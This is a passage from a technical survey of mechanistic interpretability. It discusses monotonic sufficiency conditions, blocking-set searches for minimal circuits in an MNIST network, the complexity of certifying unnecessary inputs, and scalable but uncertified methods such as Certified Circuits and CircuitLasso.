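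*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a condition under which sufficiency is monotonic, so one pass of greedy deletion yields a minimal circuit. The condition applies to circuits that must be both input-robust and patching-robust. The region that supplies the replacement values must contain the input region, and its activations must be closed under concatenation. That is, if one image sets some units to certain values and a second image sets others, a single image in the region must produce all of these values together.

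Under this condition, adding a unit to a robust circuit cannot break it, because the value the unit now computes was already among the replacements the circuit was robust to.

The paper does not discuss that this condition is much stricter than it looks. In a layered network, the first hidden layer determines the second, but the condition requires every combination of their values to be possible. It therefore fails for the MNIST network whenever the second hidden layer's values vary within the region. Sufficiency may still be monotonic in such cases, but the theorem does not prove it.

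A different patching rule would guarantee monotonicity. The verifier could let each removed unit vary independently within its own range. It would calculate these ranges layer by layer, so that each covers every value the unit could take when earlier units vary in the same way. This test is stricter, so the circuits would probably be larger.

The paper searches for the smallest robust circuit using blocking sets, the counterpart of necessary circuits. A blocking set shares at least one unit with every robust circuit. If robustness is monotonic, deleting a set from the whole model is enough to test whether it is blocking, and the smallest robust circuit is the smallest set that contains a unit from every blocking set.

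The algorithm tests deleting single units, then pairs, then triples, skipping sets that contain a known blocking set. After each round, a solver called RC2 finds the smallest set that contains at least one unit from every blocking set found so far. No robust circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the set is itself a robust circuit, it is a minimum one.

The earlier network with eight hidden neurons shows how this works for ordinary sufficiency. Neurons 2, 5 and 7 each add 1 to the output, and any two of them are enough. No single deletion changes the output, so the first round finds no blocking sets. In the second round, deleting any two of these three neurons changes the output, which gives the blocking sets {2, 5}, {2, 7} and {5, 7}. A smallest set that hits all three is {5, 7}, which is a sufficient circuit. The algorithm has tested 8 single deletions and 28 pairs, while an exhaustive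 search would run 256 circuits.

For the MNIST network, the paper applied this algorithm to 50 images individually, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. This takes up to 6,579 verification queries per image, which were run in 14 parallel processes with a limit of 30 seconds per query. In some runs, the solver's set passed verification, and some circuits from greedy deletion were as small as the lower bound. No circuit was smaller than the bound, as expected if robustness is monotonic. But because the theorem's condition fails, neither the bound nor the minimality of these circuits is fully proven.

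Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit was the fastest method in this experiment, but it returned larger circuits than greedy deletion. The search for blocking sets was the slowest.

The method depends on blocking sets being small, and redundancy makes them larger. In the earlier example with ten copies of the neuron for each step, testing sets of up to three would find no blocking sets, so the lower bound would stay at zero.

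### Certifying that inputs are unnecessary

A related problem is to prove that a fixed model gives the same answers without some of its inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines whether the remaining inputs still determine the correct decision in every allowed case. The paper distinguishes this from the search for an internal circuit, but the two overlap when an analyst deletes input neurons. If every combination of input values is allowed, fixing the omitted inputs at zero preserves all decisions if and only if the remaining inputs determine them.

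In that case, the only smallest set contains the inputs that can each change the decision while the others stay fixed. There is no need to search among sets, but checking a single input is still coNP-complete if the model is a compact logic circuit. If some input combinations cannot occur, different sets may suffice. Finding one within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because the method must choose a set and then check it on all allowed inputs. Hidden neurons lack a unique smallest set even when all input combinations can occur. For example, the eight-neuron network has three smallest sufficient circuits.

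Simas also audited a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. The program tried all 65,536 sets of blocks and found that the smallest set that determines every prediction on the 510 distinct test inputs has 11 blocks. Across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, the tree needs 15. A selection that is exact on the test inputs can therefore fail on other inputs, as can a locally sufficient circuit.

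The larger audit required comparing 7,260 pairs of leaves rather than running the tree billions of times. Each of the tree's 121 leaves covers a box of inputs with the same prediction. If two leaves with different predictions overlap on all blocks but one, that block is necessary. This method is tractable, not just feasible for a tree of this size, because the work grows polynomially with the number of leaves and blocks. It relies on the structure of decision trees, which neural networks lack.

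For other models, Simas gives a check that searches for two inputs that agree on the retained values but require different decisions. It takes about N·b^(w+1) steps, where N is the size of the search problem, b is the largest number of values a variable can have, and w is the width of a given tree decomposition of the search problem. The check is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in b and w together. The search problem contains two copies of the model, and w can be large even if the model itself has a simple structure.

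### Methods that scale without certifying the circuit

Researchers can work with larger models if they give up guarantees about what the circuit computes. *Certified Circuits* guarantees only that the choice of components is stable. The method removes each example from the data with probability p, runs an existing discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component in the circuit if the estimated chance that the algorithm selects it exceeds a threshold τ, excludes it if the estimated chance that the algorithm omits it exceeds τ, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

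With a chosen level of confidence, the decisions stay the same after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Each run then uses only about a tenth of the examples, so a guarantee against more changes requires a larger dataset or less data per run. On GPT-2 small, the method finds circuits with up to 80 per cent fewer edges than those of the underlying algorithm, at the same or higher accuracy. It can run on a model of this size because it never has to prove that a circuit is sufficient or minimal, but this also means that a discovery algorithm that always made the same mistake would receive a perfect certificate.

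CircuitLasso, the regression method of Yin and colleagues, has an explicit polynomial cost. For M recorded inputs and L locations in the model with d neurons each, the cost is on the order of

M·L(L − 1)·d² / (2√ε),

where ε here is the permitted error of the numerical optimisation. Doubling the width quadruples the cost, as does, roughly, doubling the number of locations. Neither quantity appears in an exponent, so the method needs no small parameter to avoid exponential growth.

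Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two gradient-based methods on 17 tasks in transformers whose circuits are known. CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task, and the other two took 33.7 and 49.1 seconds. Its circuits differed from the known ones by an average of 3.16 edges, and those of the other two differed by 3.61 and 2.98. A version of CircuitLasso that allows nonlinear relationships reduced the difference to 2.84 edges but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version.

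CircuitLasso avoids the exponential search because it does not certify that its circuit is sufficient or as small as possible. In the 17 tasks, 81 per cent of its errors were missing edges, which can make a circuit insufficient. Its edges can also reflect coincidences in the data. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences.

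All hidden neurons in the clique network have the same activation, so regression cannot distinguish the clique's neurons from the rest.
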